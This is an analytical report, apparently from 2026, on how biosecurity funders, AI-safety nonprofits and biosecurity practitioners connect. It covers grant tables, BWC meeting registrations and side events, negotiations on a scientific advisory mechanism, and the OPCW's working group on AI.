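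Several of them also knew one another before they took their present jobs. Rios Rojas's CSER page lists a 2020 review of developments in bioengineering, written by Rios Rojas, Sundaram, Millett, Nelson and Malcolm Dando, a veteran Bradford scholar of biological weapons, among others. In 2023, Rose, Nelson and colleagues commented on British policy with Sundaram, Millett and two others from CSER in *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*. Three organisations collaborated on that response, but an official would be wrong to count it as three separate opinions, since Millett and Nelson had both worked at the same Oxford institute.

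### Fellowships

Fellowships let early-career people meet both communities before choosing one. In 2023, Rose joined the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity programme at Johns Hopkins, which gives newcomers a place in an established centre. She also held a biosecurity fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security think tank. Open Philanthropy has funded both programmes and CLTR, though not necessarily while Rose was at each.

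Open Philanthropy also pays individuals directly. It recommended a total of $520,252 to support people early in their work or study in biosecurity. Other sums went to a policy fellowship at the University of Maryland and to fellowships for attending conferences. In a talk at an effective altruism conference, *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, Zabel said that few of the movement's members worked on biosecurity, but that she hoped the number was growing. Open Philanthropy had already made large grants by then, so its funding seems to have reached the field before most of the movement's members did.

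MATS fellows are aspiring AI-safety researchers, and SecureBio's scientists are among the mentors who supervise their projects. A fellow with a background in machine learning can learn from a virologist which test results a laboratory scientist would take seriously. This is one of the few arrangements in which practitioners teach AI-safety researchers rather than give them questions or forecasts. It leads more naturally to jobs testing AI models than to work in a laboratory or on a treaty.

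### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy entered the field after a brief study, now on its site as Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*. According to the study, the US government had spent nearly $6 billion on biosecurity in 2012 and philanthropists were doing little. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million, its largest biosecurity grant until then. It did so because few people were working on global catastrophic risks and there was little independent policy research in biosecurity, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People*. It later gave the center another $20,192,755 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019). The two grants make up roughly a seventh of the at least $260 million that the biosecurity fund has given.

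The table lists some of the larger biosecurity grants to organisations that work on policy, detection or AI testing. The sums for the later grants come mostly from Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, a list that is ordered from newest to oldest but gives dates for few of its entries.

| Recipient | Kind of body | Sum | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Established university centre | $16 million | 2017 | Research and policy on biological risks |
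| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Established university centre | $20.2 million | 2019 | Policy research, advocacy and a fellowship |
| NTI | Established nonprofit | $1.9 million | After July 2018 | Catastrophic biological risks |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Policy group on extreme risks | $5.1 million | About 2024 | General support |
| SecureBio | Specialist AI-biosecurity nonprofit | $4 million | November 2024 | General support |
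| Council on Strategic Risks | Security think tank | $6.5 million | About 2025 | Fellowships, policy and running costs |
| SecureBio | Specialist AI-biosecurity nonprofit | $3.4 million | February 2025 | Detecting new pathogens |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | US policy body | $4.6 million | 2025 | General support |

The early money went mainly to established bodies, and the later money has been more mixed. SecureBio, the Council on Strategic Risks, CLTR and the Bipartisan Commission received 71% of the $34.4 million in one run of 25 grants on the list, from about 2023 to 2025. Johns Hopkins received only $86,981 in that run, for a scholars' programme. VERTIC, whose director had hoped for new funders, is not among the recipients.

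About $4.5 million of the $34.4 million went to working scientists for projects unrelated to chatbots. It paid for antiviral drug projects at the University of Utah and two companies, and for a South African study of ultraviolet light as a disinfectant. A virologist who needs a drug tested may find such a grant far more useful than a fee for writing questions, and may never learn that the donor also funds AI safety research.

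In the same run, the donor filed only one grant under risks from advanced AI, $2.32 million to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. The donor has separate programmes for AI and biosecurity, so the two communities can share a funder but deal with different officers.

There are few other donors, and some of them consult one another. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, published a guide to catastrophic biological risks that two outside experts reviewed, one from Open Philanthropy and one from Effective Giving, another grant-making organisation. A donor who used the guide for a second opinion would therefore get one that Open Philanthropy's own specialist had reviewed. But Klein, Hobson and Sundaram (2023) wrote CSER's report on a BWC workshop with a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, so CSER did not have to rely on Open Philanthropy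 for that work on the treaty.

### A donor with a stake in an AI company

In 2026 SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, more than all its known Open Philanthropy grants combined. The money pays for SecureBio's detection team, which reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs to find new pathogens without knowing in advance what to look for. SecureBio wants to get usable results within three days of taking a sample, down from fourteen.

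SecureBio's AI team tests OpenAI's models, so the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio raises a question about independence. SecureBio says that its AI and detection teams have separate leaders and budgets, that only the detection team may spend the money, and that the grant does not limit what anyone at SecureBio can say. These protections are sensible, but the foundation is still not a disinterested donor, because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company and the two boards have almost the same members.

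A member of the detection team who helped to obtain the grant has been unusually open about the problem. This person thinks the best evidence of independence is that the AI team published its criticisms of GPT-5.5 while the grant was still undecided, and that the more likely danger is a slow drift towards generosity that nobody asks for. They also feared that OpenAI might use the grant as proof of responsibility and so escape pressure to take costlier steps. One critical report is encouraging, but it came from a team that knew people were watching for bias, and drift of this kind would show only over several years.

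### Lentzos's objection

Filippa Lentzos of King's College London questioned the influence of rich donors before most of these grants existed. In *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017), she observed that bioterrorism was getting attention again, this time because of a philanthropist rather than an attack. She thinks terrorists have neither the ability nor much motive to use powerful biological weapons, and that talk of bioterrorism can distract governments from the weapons programmes of states.

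In 2019 she criticised Open Philanthropy's biosecurity funding. She argued that biosecurity covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, but that the new money was going towards worldwide catastrophes, which are among the least likely risks, and taking up much of the field's experienced research capacity. She feared that this could permanently change how specialists think, what they study and which policies they recommend. She also argued that the donor had gained influence faster than scholars could examine the effects.

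People sympathetic to Open Philanthropy argued that an unlikely event can deserve most of the money if it would be bad enough, and that governments tend to neglect such events because they plan around the next election. They also argued that no source of funds is neutral, so a field that depended on ministries would have its own bias, and that a new donor may enlarge a field without taking anything from its other subjects. One defender, a professional adviser to philanthropists, admitted to being biased. Others thought Lentzos had named few concrete harms, and wanted an outside study or a survey of leading specialists to find out whether there were any.

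Lentzos and the donor's supporters agree on the facts more than one might expect. NTI's biography of Yassif credits her grants with having "rebuilt the field" and started a new discussion of global catastrophic biological risks, the same change that worried Lentzos. Later grants were concentrated on four bodies, which also fits her account. But the grant that brought Yassif to NTI included work to strengthen the BWC and reduce threats from "powerful actors", which presumably includes states. The donor also gave Wilton Park, a British Foreign Office conference centre, $43,484 for a retreat on the BWC. It has therefore funded some of the subjects Lentzos cares about, although the sums are small beside its other grants.

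The donor's influence depends on how broadly the field is defined. A contractor for Open Philanthropy made a rough estimate, based on about 40 hours of work, that all biosecurity philanthropy comes to around $1 billion a year, with about 4% of it from donors linked to effective altruism. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation gave the most, largely for vaccines, disease surveillance and basic research on how pathogens cause illness. A vaccine researcher can therefore ignore Open Philanthropy, but a specialist in engineered pandemics can't easily do so, because the contractor found little money for that work from anyone else. Lentzos's warning applies to these specialists, who are also the group that AI-safety nonprofits usually deal with.

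### The funder as gatekeeper

A researcher in the effective altruism movement who held an Open Philanthropy scholarship wrote that the donor's staff acted as gatekeepers for all the movement's efforts to bring people into biosecurity. The researcher described the staff as more cautious about information hazards than some outside experts and too busy to explain their reasoning to newcomers, so junior people deferred to them and kept to a short list of approved ideas. A professor friendly to the movement reportedly could not see how its members expected to solve a problem they would not discuss.

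A grant-maker at Effective Giving partly agreed, but thought that much of the silence had nothing to do with dangerous information. Publishing reasons takes time, and funders also worry about public relations and what future donors will think. Those obstacles are easier to remove. Tessa Alexanian, now technical lead at IBBIS, and an Open Philanthropy staff member had already written advice for newcomers on information hazards. Alexanian accepted that some reasonable people would find it too cautious and others not cautious enough.

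The complaint is probably fair about the movement's own entry routes, since one funder paid for most of them. It applies much less to biosecurity as a whole, where a student can become a biosafety officer or work for a foreign ministry without Open Philanthropy's approval. The scholar also published the criticism while taking the donor's money, which suggests that dissent was possible, though it isn't evidence about people who kept quiet.

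### What a common funder proves

The 25 grants went to 21 recipients. A map of the field with a line between every two bodies that shared this funder would have 210 lines between those recipients, including one between a drug company and Wilton Park and another between the ultraviolet study in Pretoria and a think tank in Whitehall. The recipients need not have met, because all 210 lines would result from one organisation's 25 funding decisions.

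A common funder is weak evidence that two groups accept each other. Grants to Johns Hopkins and to an AI-safety group show that the donor thinks well of both, but not what Johns Hopkins thinks of the AI-safety group. A decision by two independent bodies to work together is better evidence, because each commits its own time and reputation and either could have refused. The UN secretariat's decision to hire a former CSER researcher is stronger evidence of acceptance than a dozen shared grants, because the secretariat had nothing to gain from pleasing CSER's supporters.

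A shared funder can also make real collaboration harder to interpret. Two recipients may write a report together because they admire each other's work or because they expect the donor to like it. Usually both motives are present, and outsiders cannot separate them. A useful check is whether the two bodies still cooperate on something the donor doesn't pay for. Shared funding can also help create real ties. Grants paid for the fellowships and some of the jobs through which people got to know each other, and a relationship that began with a donor's introduction can later continue without the donor.

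### Control over people and grants

Donors choose the broad subject but leave recipients more freedom than survey organisers leave respondents. CLTR's $5.1 million and SecureBio's $4 million were for general support, so the recipients could decide which questions to study. The OpenAI Foundation's grant is much narrower. Even an organisation with general support knows roughly what its funder cares about and will have to ask for more when the money runs out.

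Practitioners have the most power as staff. At SecureBio, biologists lead the AI work and can decide what to test, and a former treaty official runs IBBIS. Staff can change or stop a result in ways that a paid question writer cannot. They can also resign, as the detection team member promised to do if anyone used the grant to put pressure on the AI team. Donors can use their power less visibly, by declining to renew a grant without giving a reason.

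People and projects have often outlasted the arrangements that brought them in. IBBIS began as an NTI project and has since become separate. Yassif came to NTI on a three-year grant and worked there for years afterward. Sundaram was appointed to a British government council on engineering biology in September 2023 and still sits on it, under its new name, although her secondment seems to be over.

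## Biological Weapons Convention meetings

A nonprofit with no former treaty official on its staff can still meet diplomats, because the Geneva meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are partly open to outsiders. The Working Group of the treaty's member states meets for a week or two at a time to negotiate measures to strengthen the treaty. The annual Meeting of States Parties, planned for three days each December, deals mostly with money, dates and running the programme. Both take place in the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters.

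### What a badge allows

Registration is not difficult. The treaty's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, set out the procedure for the December 2025 meetings in a practical guide, *Seventh Session of the Working Group* (2025). A nonprofit or university sends a letter on its official letterhead naming its attendees. If it has never attended a BWC meeting, it must also describe its earlier dealings with the UN on disarmament and supply a mission statement. A young AI-safety group may have few such dealings to describe, though the guide sets no minimum. The secretariat pays for travel and hotels only for experts it sponsors under a programme meant for developing countries.

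The badge admits its holder to public sessions. A screen outside each room shows whether the session is public or private, and only member states may attend private ones. The UN also streams the public sessions live and archives them, so a nonprofit can follow them without going to Geneva. The discussion can be quite detailed. In a United Nations transcript from August 2026, the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, turns to paragraph 9 on page 24 of the draft and tells delegates that he wants no more of "my capital wants, my delegation wants". The secretariat posts the draft online, so anyone with a copy can hear which country objects to which word.

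Nonprofits can speak when the organisers make time for them. The secretariat planned an "informal session" for their statements on the second day of the December 2025 Meeting of States Parties, according to the meeting's *Provisional programme of work* (2025). They can't submit working papers, the official documents in which governments make proposals, and they can't introduce or amend text.

Nonprofits also cannot vote, though the Working Group decides by consensus and holds no votes. Any member state can therefore hold up a paragraph indefinitely by objecting, a power that nonprofits lack.

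### The closed rooms

The most important work at Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) meetings often happens in sessions that nonprofit observers cannot attend. Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports on BWC meetings for the BioWeapons Prevention Project since 2006, described the August 2026 session in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). On the first day, delegations refused in public to confirm wording that they had accepted in informal talks. The chair tried one small meeting, which was crowded and achieved little, and ended the day early. From Wednesday he moved most of the work into small closed groups, each on one cluster of disputes. The diplomats who led the groups later reported in public, sometimes in a sentence or two, that they had made some progress.

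Guthrie, a reporter with twenty years of contacts, is a registered outsider and the only person in his organisation's delegation. He found it hard to judge the mood of the meeting on the first day because few delegations had spoken and he could talk only to "a slightly random selection of delegates", some of them wary of saying much. A newcomer from an AI-safety group, without those contacts, will find out less than he did.

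Some governments also have trouble following the small groups. Several delegations had only one person available most of the time, and they told Guthrie privately that they couldn't keep up with parallel meetings. An outsider who can quickly explain a technical paragraph is probably most useful to delegations of this size. The official papers don't record this help, so it's hard to tell how much of it AI-safety groups provide.

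Members of national delegations can also enter the closed meetings. Governments choose their own delegates, and some choose scholars or people from nonprofits. Germany's delegation in August 2025 included Una Jakob of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. Uganda's delegation in December 2025 included Peter Babigumira Ahabwe, a public health specialist whom the delegate list also identifies as a director of Nuo Bioscience, a non-governmental organisation. A place on a delegation is more useful than a visitor's badge, but governments give it to individuals they trust, and organisations can't apply for it.

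### Who registers

The UN publishes a list of participants for each meeting, so attendance is one of the few ties between the two communities that anyone can count. The table uses the BWC Working Group's list for August 2023, the United Nations list for August 2025 and the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional list of participants* (2025) for December 2025.

| Meeting | Nonprofits, universities and similar bodies | People they named | AI-safety groups, strict count | AI-safety groups, wide count |
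|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group, August 2023 | 21 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Working Group, August 2025 | 28 | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Meeting of States Parties, December 2025 | 30 | About 150 | 2 | 5 |

The count includes each heading in the non-governmental section once, under its own name, regardless of who is in its delegation. The strict column has only bodies whose main purpose is to reduce large-scale harm from AI. These are the Safe AI Forum, which sent two people, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which sent six and has concentrated on AI governance since 2023. The wide column adds three bodies for which AI is one concern among several. These are the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, David Manheim's Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, and AiXist, which also works on chemical weapons. Three of AiXist's four delegates are also listed under the Middle East Treaty Organization,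 a disarmament group, so AiXist looks more like disarmament specialists who have taken up AI than the reverse. The count ends in December 2025, so it leaves out the August 2026 list, which is in the catalogue at CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group plus associated Meetings of States Parties*.

The Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, SecureBio and Active Site have done or paid for much of the work on whether AI helps people make biological weapons, but none of them is on any of the three registration lists for the Convention's meetings. Twelve organisations are on all three lists, including VERTIC, King's College London, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Council on Strategic Risks. None of the twelve is an AI-safety group.

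Absence from the lists does not prove that a body is an outsider. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which is as established as any nonprofit in the field, appears under its own name only in August 2025. The rise from none to two AI-safety groups, or to five on the wide count, also calls for some caution, because the August lists are for sessions of the Working Group and the December list is for a different kind of meeting, which may attract different people. The number of organisations grew between the two August sessions, but neither included an AI-safety group.

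Counting organisations by name also misses people who registered as guests in another group's delegation. NTI's ten-person delegation in August 2025 included Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, along with people from a vaccine coalition and a British research agency. The most mixed delegation was in December, from INHR, a nonprofit that has registered both a human rights officer and AI programme officers. Its fifteen members included the head of global affairs at the AI developer Anthropic, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum and a biosecurity officer from Open Philanthropy, an AI-safety donor. They also included the deputy director of the Johns Hopkins center, the founding director of Tianjin University's biosafety centre and a retired Indian general.

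Attending as another organisation's guest has practical advantages. The registration rules have no category for companies (although Biosecure Ltd, a consultancy, registered under its own name in August 2025), and a newcomer who joins an experienced delegation doesn't have to show a record of work with the UN. Guests can also change hosts, as Nicole Wheeler of the British research agency did when she came with NTI in August and was on INHR's list in December. The arrangement suggests good relations between host and guest, since NTI presumably would not let someone it thought foolish attend under its name, but it gives the guest's organisation no standing of its own in Geneva.

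Finally, the lists show only who registered. Nonprofits send in their representatives' names by letter beforehand, and some of those people may never have arrived. Those who came to the December 2025 meeting found it shorter than planned, as it closed on the day it opened. Russia repeated procedural objections that it had raised in each of the previous two years. The chair suspended the meeting for consultations, which were meant to last 20 minutes but took 90, and then announced that the whole meeting would be procedural. Guthrie's account, CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), notes that about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia.

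The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025) lists thirty non-governmental organisations and research institutes as attending, which matches the count above. It also records that the states never adopted the programme of work, which included a slot for nonprofits' statements on the second day. The 44 written statements that became official documents came from governments that had lost their chance to speak, not from nonprofits. Still, one online registration covered both December meetings, and someone who had also attended the Working Group the week before would have had five days of talks and side events.

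### Side events

A side event lets a nonprofit choose the subject. The organiser submits an online form some weeks in advance, and the secretariat passes it to the meeting's office-holders, who are diplomats, for approval. Rooms are scarce because the Palais is under renovation. The events run before the morning session or during the two-hour lunch break, so they overlap with mealtimes but not with the negotiation.

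AI had become a regular subject at the meetings by 2025. At the August session, NTI held an event to present a statement by its AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) advertised as a meeting of biosecurity and AI experts. The programme for 11 December included a 45-minute event at 9 a.m. called "AI and the BWC". The UN's timetable, *AI and the BWC* (2025), lists no organiser or speakers, so the event can't be attributed to either the AI-safety or the biosecurity community.

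Governments are also interested in AI as a way to verify compliance with the treaty. On 15 December 2025 the United States held an event on President Trump's proposal to use it for this purpose. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, gave the keynote. Guthrie took his presence as a sign of the political attention the idea was getting, though many aspects of it were unresolved. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion, so AI-safety groups that present detailed findings about the latest models will probably be speaking to people who are still discussing what AI is.

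The programme for August 2026, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists twelve side events. Three were about AI, and AI-safety groups organised or co-organised two of those.

The first was a simulation called *Outbreak Unknown*, which UNODA ran with AI Safety Asia. Diplomats, who needed no technical background, worked in teams through a fast-moving health emergency that involved AI, then discussed what it meant for the treaty. The speakers were two people from AI Safety Asia, one from UNODA and Clarissa Rios Rojas, the former Cambridge researcher who now works in the treaty's secretariat. The simulation was part of a series funded by the European Union. Running it together gave AI Safety Asia a closer relationship with the UN office that serves the treaty than hiring a room for an event would have.

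The Simon Institute organised the second, *Frontier AI and Emerging Biological Risk*, and brought in speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, along with Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, to brief member states. Few organisations could put American and Chinese AI developers on one panel in front of arms-control diplomats, and VERTIC or King's College would have had more trouble doing so.

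But three of the event's four speakers worked for organisations that build AI models. The institute also began its description of the event by asserting that frontier AI is starting to lower the barriers of tacit knowledge and planning. That reading of the evidence is defensible but not settled, since the largest laboratory trial with beginners did not establish it. The institute then promised an account of what the evidence "does and does not yet support", which is the right subject for 45 minutes. A scientist who had run one of the trials would have been the best person to give it.

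The United States and Germany organized the third AI event, which dealt with practical uses of AI in carrying out the treaty. Its speakers included Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg, a regular at BWC meetings. At these events, governments presented AI as a tool for arms control, while the nonprofits presented it as a danger. The two views are compatible, but diplomats who attend only one event will get a different idea of why AI is on the agenda depending on which one they attend.

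Johns Hopkins held a briefing that week on mirror biology, which concerns possible organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Two member states, Panama and Peru, co-organised it, and the panel included speakers from Uganda, China, North Macedonia and the World Health Organization. The organisers had also identified the parts of the treaty that could deal with the subject, including the future science mechanism and the information that states exchange each year. The AI-safety groups still lack these advantages. The Simon Institute's event had no state backing and left open how the BWC might respond. Only member states can propose text, so a topic backed by two governments has a much better chance of getting into a document.

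### Briefings online

Between sessions, UN bodies also hold online briefings, which people can attend without a badge. On 26 November 2025 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held one on AI tools that design biological molecules. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) lists the speakers as Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a researcher from RAND Europe, the founder of SynBio Africa and a scientist from University College Cork. Rios Rojas moderated this briefing and another on 5 February 2026, which had speakers from the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI.

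The February briefing matters for the count because neither of those organisations had registered under its own name for any of the three meetings in the table. Both could reach a treaty audience remotely. Their subject also suited the format, because the organisers wanted an explanation of frontier AI, which these groups know best, and did not need their views on export controls.

Rios Rojas is the secretariat's contact for side events, moderated both briefings, and spoke at the simulation. This is partly her job, but it means that a good share of the contact between AI-safety groups and the treaty's staff goes through her, and the relationship might weaken if she moved to another post.

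It is hard to find a paragraph in the draft that a side event produced. The five closed groups active in August 2026 dealt with trade restrictions, transparency measures, compliance and verification, a trust fund, and scientific advice, and none was about AI. In his opening remarks, the chair referred to recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand them. He did not say where he had learned of this. The groups' topics and the chair's remarks suggest that AI is now part of how participants explain the treaty's urgency but has not been one of the things they bargain over.

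### A scientific advisory body

A proposed mechanism for advice on science and technology is the only item in the negotiation that could give AI specialists a lasting role. Unlike the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the BWC has no scientific advisory board, so each government relies on its own experts to judge what a new technology means for the treaty. The 2022 review conference proposed the mechanism and told the Working Group to recommend how it should operate.

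The draft divides the work among several bodies, described in Guthrie's August 2026 reports. A Review Group would discuss scientific topics and report to the member states every year. A smaller Reporting Committee would consist of appointed members, and the states could meet informally to replace any who left. Temporary working groups could study a particular subject "for a specific time", and a panel on AI would most naturally be one of these. The review conference, held every five years, would receive a compilation of the annual reports. Delegations had provisionally agreed to most of this by the end of the August session.

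Delegations had more trouble agreeing on how to choose the experts. They have long agreed that experts should act as individuals, not as government representatives, but they were still arguing about geography and gender. Niger proposed that the selection reflect equitable geographical "representation", a stronger term than "distribution", and only the United States declined to join a consensus.

Experts would have to declare conflicts of interest, but the draft had no penalty for a false or missing declaration. Delegates asked whether the member state that nominated the expert should share the blame, but did not settle the question. Guthrie, who has made such declarations as a member of advisory committees, thinks experts take them seriously because being caught would damage their reputation and future funding.

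That exchange shows that member states would make the nominations. A virologist at SecureBio or an evaluator at an AI-safety nonprofit would therefore need a government to nominate them, and would compete with people from national laboratories whom that government already knows. British nonprofits with contacts in the British government are better placed than American ones, whose government is suspicious of the scheme. The rule on conflicts would also affect these people more than most. An employee of a body that takes money from an AI company's foundation, or that tests the company's models for a fee, would have an interest to declare whenever the subject was AI.

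The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommended an independent body that includes recognised experts in the relevant fields and can call on additional expertise as needed. AI specialists have a more realistic chance of contributing as additional experts than as members. A temporary group assessing what a new model can do would need advice that few national laboratories could give.

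The science academies' umbrella body, the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), has already tested the idea at two meetings, one online in November 2023 and a smaller one in Trieste in February 2024. Both were by invitation only and followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A second report by the InterAcademy Partnership (2024) describes a further exercise on AI, in which the participants considered its effects on biosecurity and international cooperation. They endorsed the report informally and made no recommendations.

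The real body might include people like those who ran the Trieste meeting. The vice-chairs included Ahabwe, from Uganda's emergency health operations centre, and Cédric Invernizzi of Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, and one of the rapporteurs was Kayhan Azadmanesh of the Pasteur Institute of Iran. All three have served on their countries' delegations to BWC meetings in recent years. They are scientists whom governments already trust, from countries that agree on little else. AI-safety nonprofits have nobody with quite that combination of qualifications, and would do better to advise such people than to try to replace them.

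### Where the negotiations stand

The Working Group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 (Guthrie, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, CBW Events, 2025), and the chair called an extra session for February 2026. After the August session, the group had only five working days left before its mandate ends, from 7 to 11 December 2026. A Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December, and the next review conference is due in 2027.

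On paper, the group is close to finishing. By 27 August the draft had reached the seventh revision in the year's second series, and the secretariat calculated that 93.5 per cent of the text was agreed. That figure combines wording accepted in formal sessions with wording accepted only in informal talks, and delegations went back on some of the informally accepted wording in August. No state is bound by the parts it has accepted unless the states agree on the whole document.

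The remaining text contains the oldest disputes. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them equipment or biological materials, and exporting countries want to keep that decision to themselves. Delegations also disagree about how far consensus should govern the new bodies, what the annual meetings should decide, and whether any future verification should be legally binding. The science mechanism is tied to a second mechanism, on international cooperation, which matters a great deal to developing countries. Delegates rearranged paragraphs so that the two would mirror each other. A dispute about who may pay into the cooperation fund can therefore delay unrelated scientific advice on AI.

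Iran and Russia have raised the most persistent objections to the direction of the talks, and a week before the August session their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC. The United States has also been an obstacle. In August it questioned the words "legally-binding", opposed letting donors other than member states contribute to the fund, and wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China has promoted.

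On his last working day in Geneva, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, remained optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and four years of work might have been in vain. Guthrie agreed that the schedule was tight, but said diplomats usually make their final compromises just before a deadline. He had also heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might work better. One candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could provide a framework for scientific advice connected with investigations.

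Even if the group succeeds, its decisions could take a long time to have any effect. The chair wanted the 2027 review conference to be able to put them into practice at once. If it only begins another process, the states may have to wait until the following conference in 2032, which is an extremely long time in AI.

### Is an agreement on AI and bioweapons realistic?

The pessimistic argument rests on the history of BWC verification. Negotiations in the 1990s on a legally binding verification protocol collapsed in 2001, and member states took 21 years to put verification back on the agenda. They have since spent more than fifty working days on the present text without finishing it, and a single country has reduced three annual meetings in a row to arguments about procedure. If these governments can't agree on how to check laboratories, which have fixed locations, it seems unrealistic to expect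 them to agree on AI models, which anyone can copy once a developer has released the weights.

An agreement about AI would also require the parties to determine when a model had become dangerous. A handful of American and British organisations own the tests for this, and they keep the most sensitive questions secret because publishing them would spoil the tests and might help someone do harm. Russia or Iran would be very unlikely to accept results from tests they could not read. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, so the parties would also have to agree on which questions a model should refuse.

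One reply is that the world doesn't need a new prohibition, because the BWC bans weapons by purpose and so already covers a pathogen designed with an AI model to hurt people. Governments lack a common understanding of what the models can do and a habit of discussing it. The science mechanism could supply both, and it is part of a text that is mostly agreed. The talks have also produced some unlikely agreements. In August, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a compromise on transparency measures, and the chair joked that the two could agree after all. Delegations accepted an updated version the same afternoon.

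This reply is right about the law and shows that something useful is within reach, but it doesn't show that a binding agreement on AI is feasible. The mechanism would give advice, which governments could ignore, and it depends on the same consensus rule that has blocked so much else. Annual reports would also lag behind the technology. The pessimists therefore seem to be right about a treaty on AI and bioweapons, at least before the 2027 conference, but wrong if they think nothing short of a treaty is worth having. For example, countries can require companies to screen DNA orders without waiting for an international agreement.

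### Who is the guest

When AI-safety nonprofits commission a test, they choose the question and invite the practitioners, but at these meetings in Geneva the practitioners are the hosts, and a nonprofit chooses the question only at its own side event. Member states picked the Working Group's seven topics in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. AI is not one of them, so it has to be raised under science and technology.

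AI-safety groups' roles at the meetings range from spectator to co-organiser. The Safe AI Forum's two delegates in December 2025 had the right to listen. AI Safety Asia helped design an exercise with UN staff. Treaty officials moderate the briefings, approve the events and lend them the UN's name, but this does not commit them to the speakers' conclusions.

Governments control the meetings almost entirely. The office-holders can turn down a side event, and any member state can block a paragraph or, as Russia has shown, most of a meeting. Outsiders have real influence only if they persuade a delegation. This protects the treaty from fashionable causes and rich donors, but a correct warning about AI can also fail because of a dispute about export licences.

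The ties are too new for anyone to know whether they will last. Among the AI-safety groups, the Simon Institute is the most likely to become a regular participant, having registered in December 2025 and held an event in August 2026. VERTIC sent people to all three of the counted meetings and will presumably keep attending even if interest in AI fades. For the newcomers, much depends on whether the Working Group agrees on its report during the five days that begin on 7 December. If it does, they will have a scientific body to approach; otherwise, their next opening may be a review conference with little progress to assess.

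## Chemists and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had a Scientific Advisory Board for more than twenty years, along with inspectors, a laboratory and a permanent staff in The Hague. BWC members are still negotiating over a similar scientific body. AI-safety nonprofits have had almost no visible role in the OPCW board's work on AI, and their ties to working chemists appear much weaker than their ties to virologists.

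### How the OPCW takes advice

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare their stockpiles and the industrial sites that handle certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors visit a small share of the industrial sites each year to check the declarations. OPCW's director of verification, Carolyn Browne, has already raised a concern about AI that an AI-safety group might bring to the organisation. OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025) reports that she told a group of experts in April 2025 that advances such as AI and synthetic biology raised doubts about whether inspections based on lists of chemicals would remain effective. She also said that almost a third of member states had not passed national laws to enforce the treaty.

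The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no comparable staff. In *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter summary from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Filippa Lentzos writes that the treaty's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 showed how hard it is to turn a strong norm into "effective institutional capacity".

The OPCW's board also took up AI early. Its members discussed the subject at a workshop in Brazil in 2017 and gave it part of a section in their 2018 report to governments, according to OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Director-General, Fernando Arias, consulted ten outside experts in April 2024. That October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat with 190 participants from 46 member states. A note from the OPCW (2025) describes the organisation's emphasis on making AI's benefits available in every region, whereas the AI-safety groups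 start from a concern with catastrophe. The OPCW also ran an AI Research Challenge, which paid four teams, including Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Korea Military Academy, to develop tools for its work.

### Who sat on the working group

The Director-General can set up a temporary working group of board members and outside experts to examine one topic. These groups often last two years, according to an OPCW leaflet by Hotchkiss and Clapham, but the group on AI had one year, 2025. Twelve of its 15 members came from outside the board. The table sorts the members and the 14 invited speakers by employer, using the lists in the group's final report.

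| Employer | Members | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|
| University | 8 | 6 |
| Technology, chemistry or consulting company | 3 | 6 |
| Armed forces or military academy | 2 | 0 |
| Government research institute or international agency | 1 | 1 |
| Other nonprofit | 1 | 1 |
| AI-safety nonprofit | 0 | 0 |

The "other nonprofits" are CAS, the American Chemical Society's information service, and an Italian foundation called Security and Freedom for Europe.

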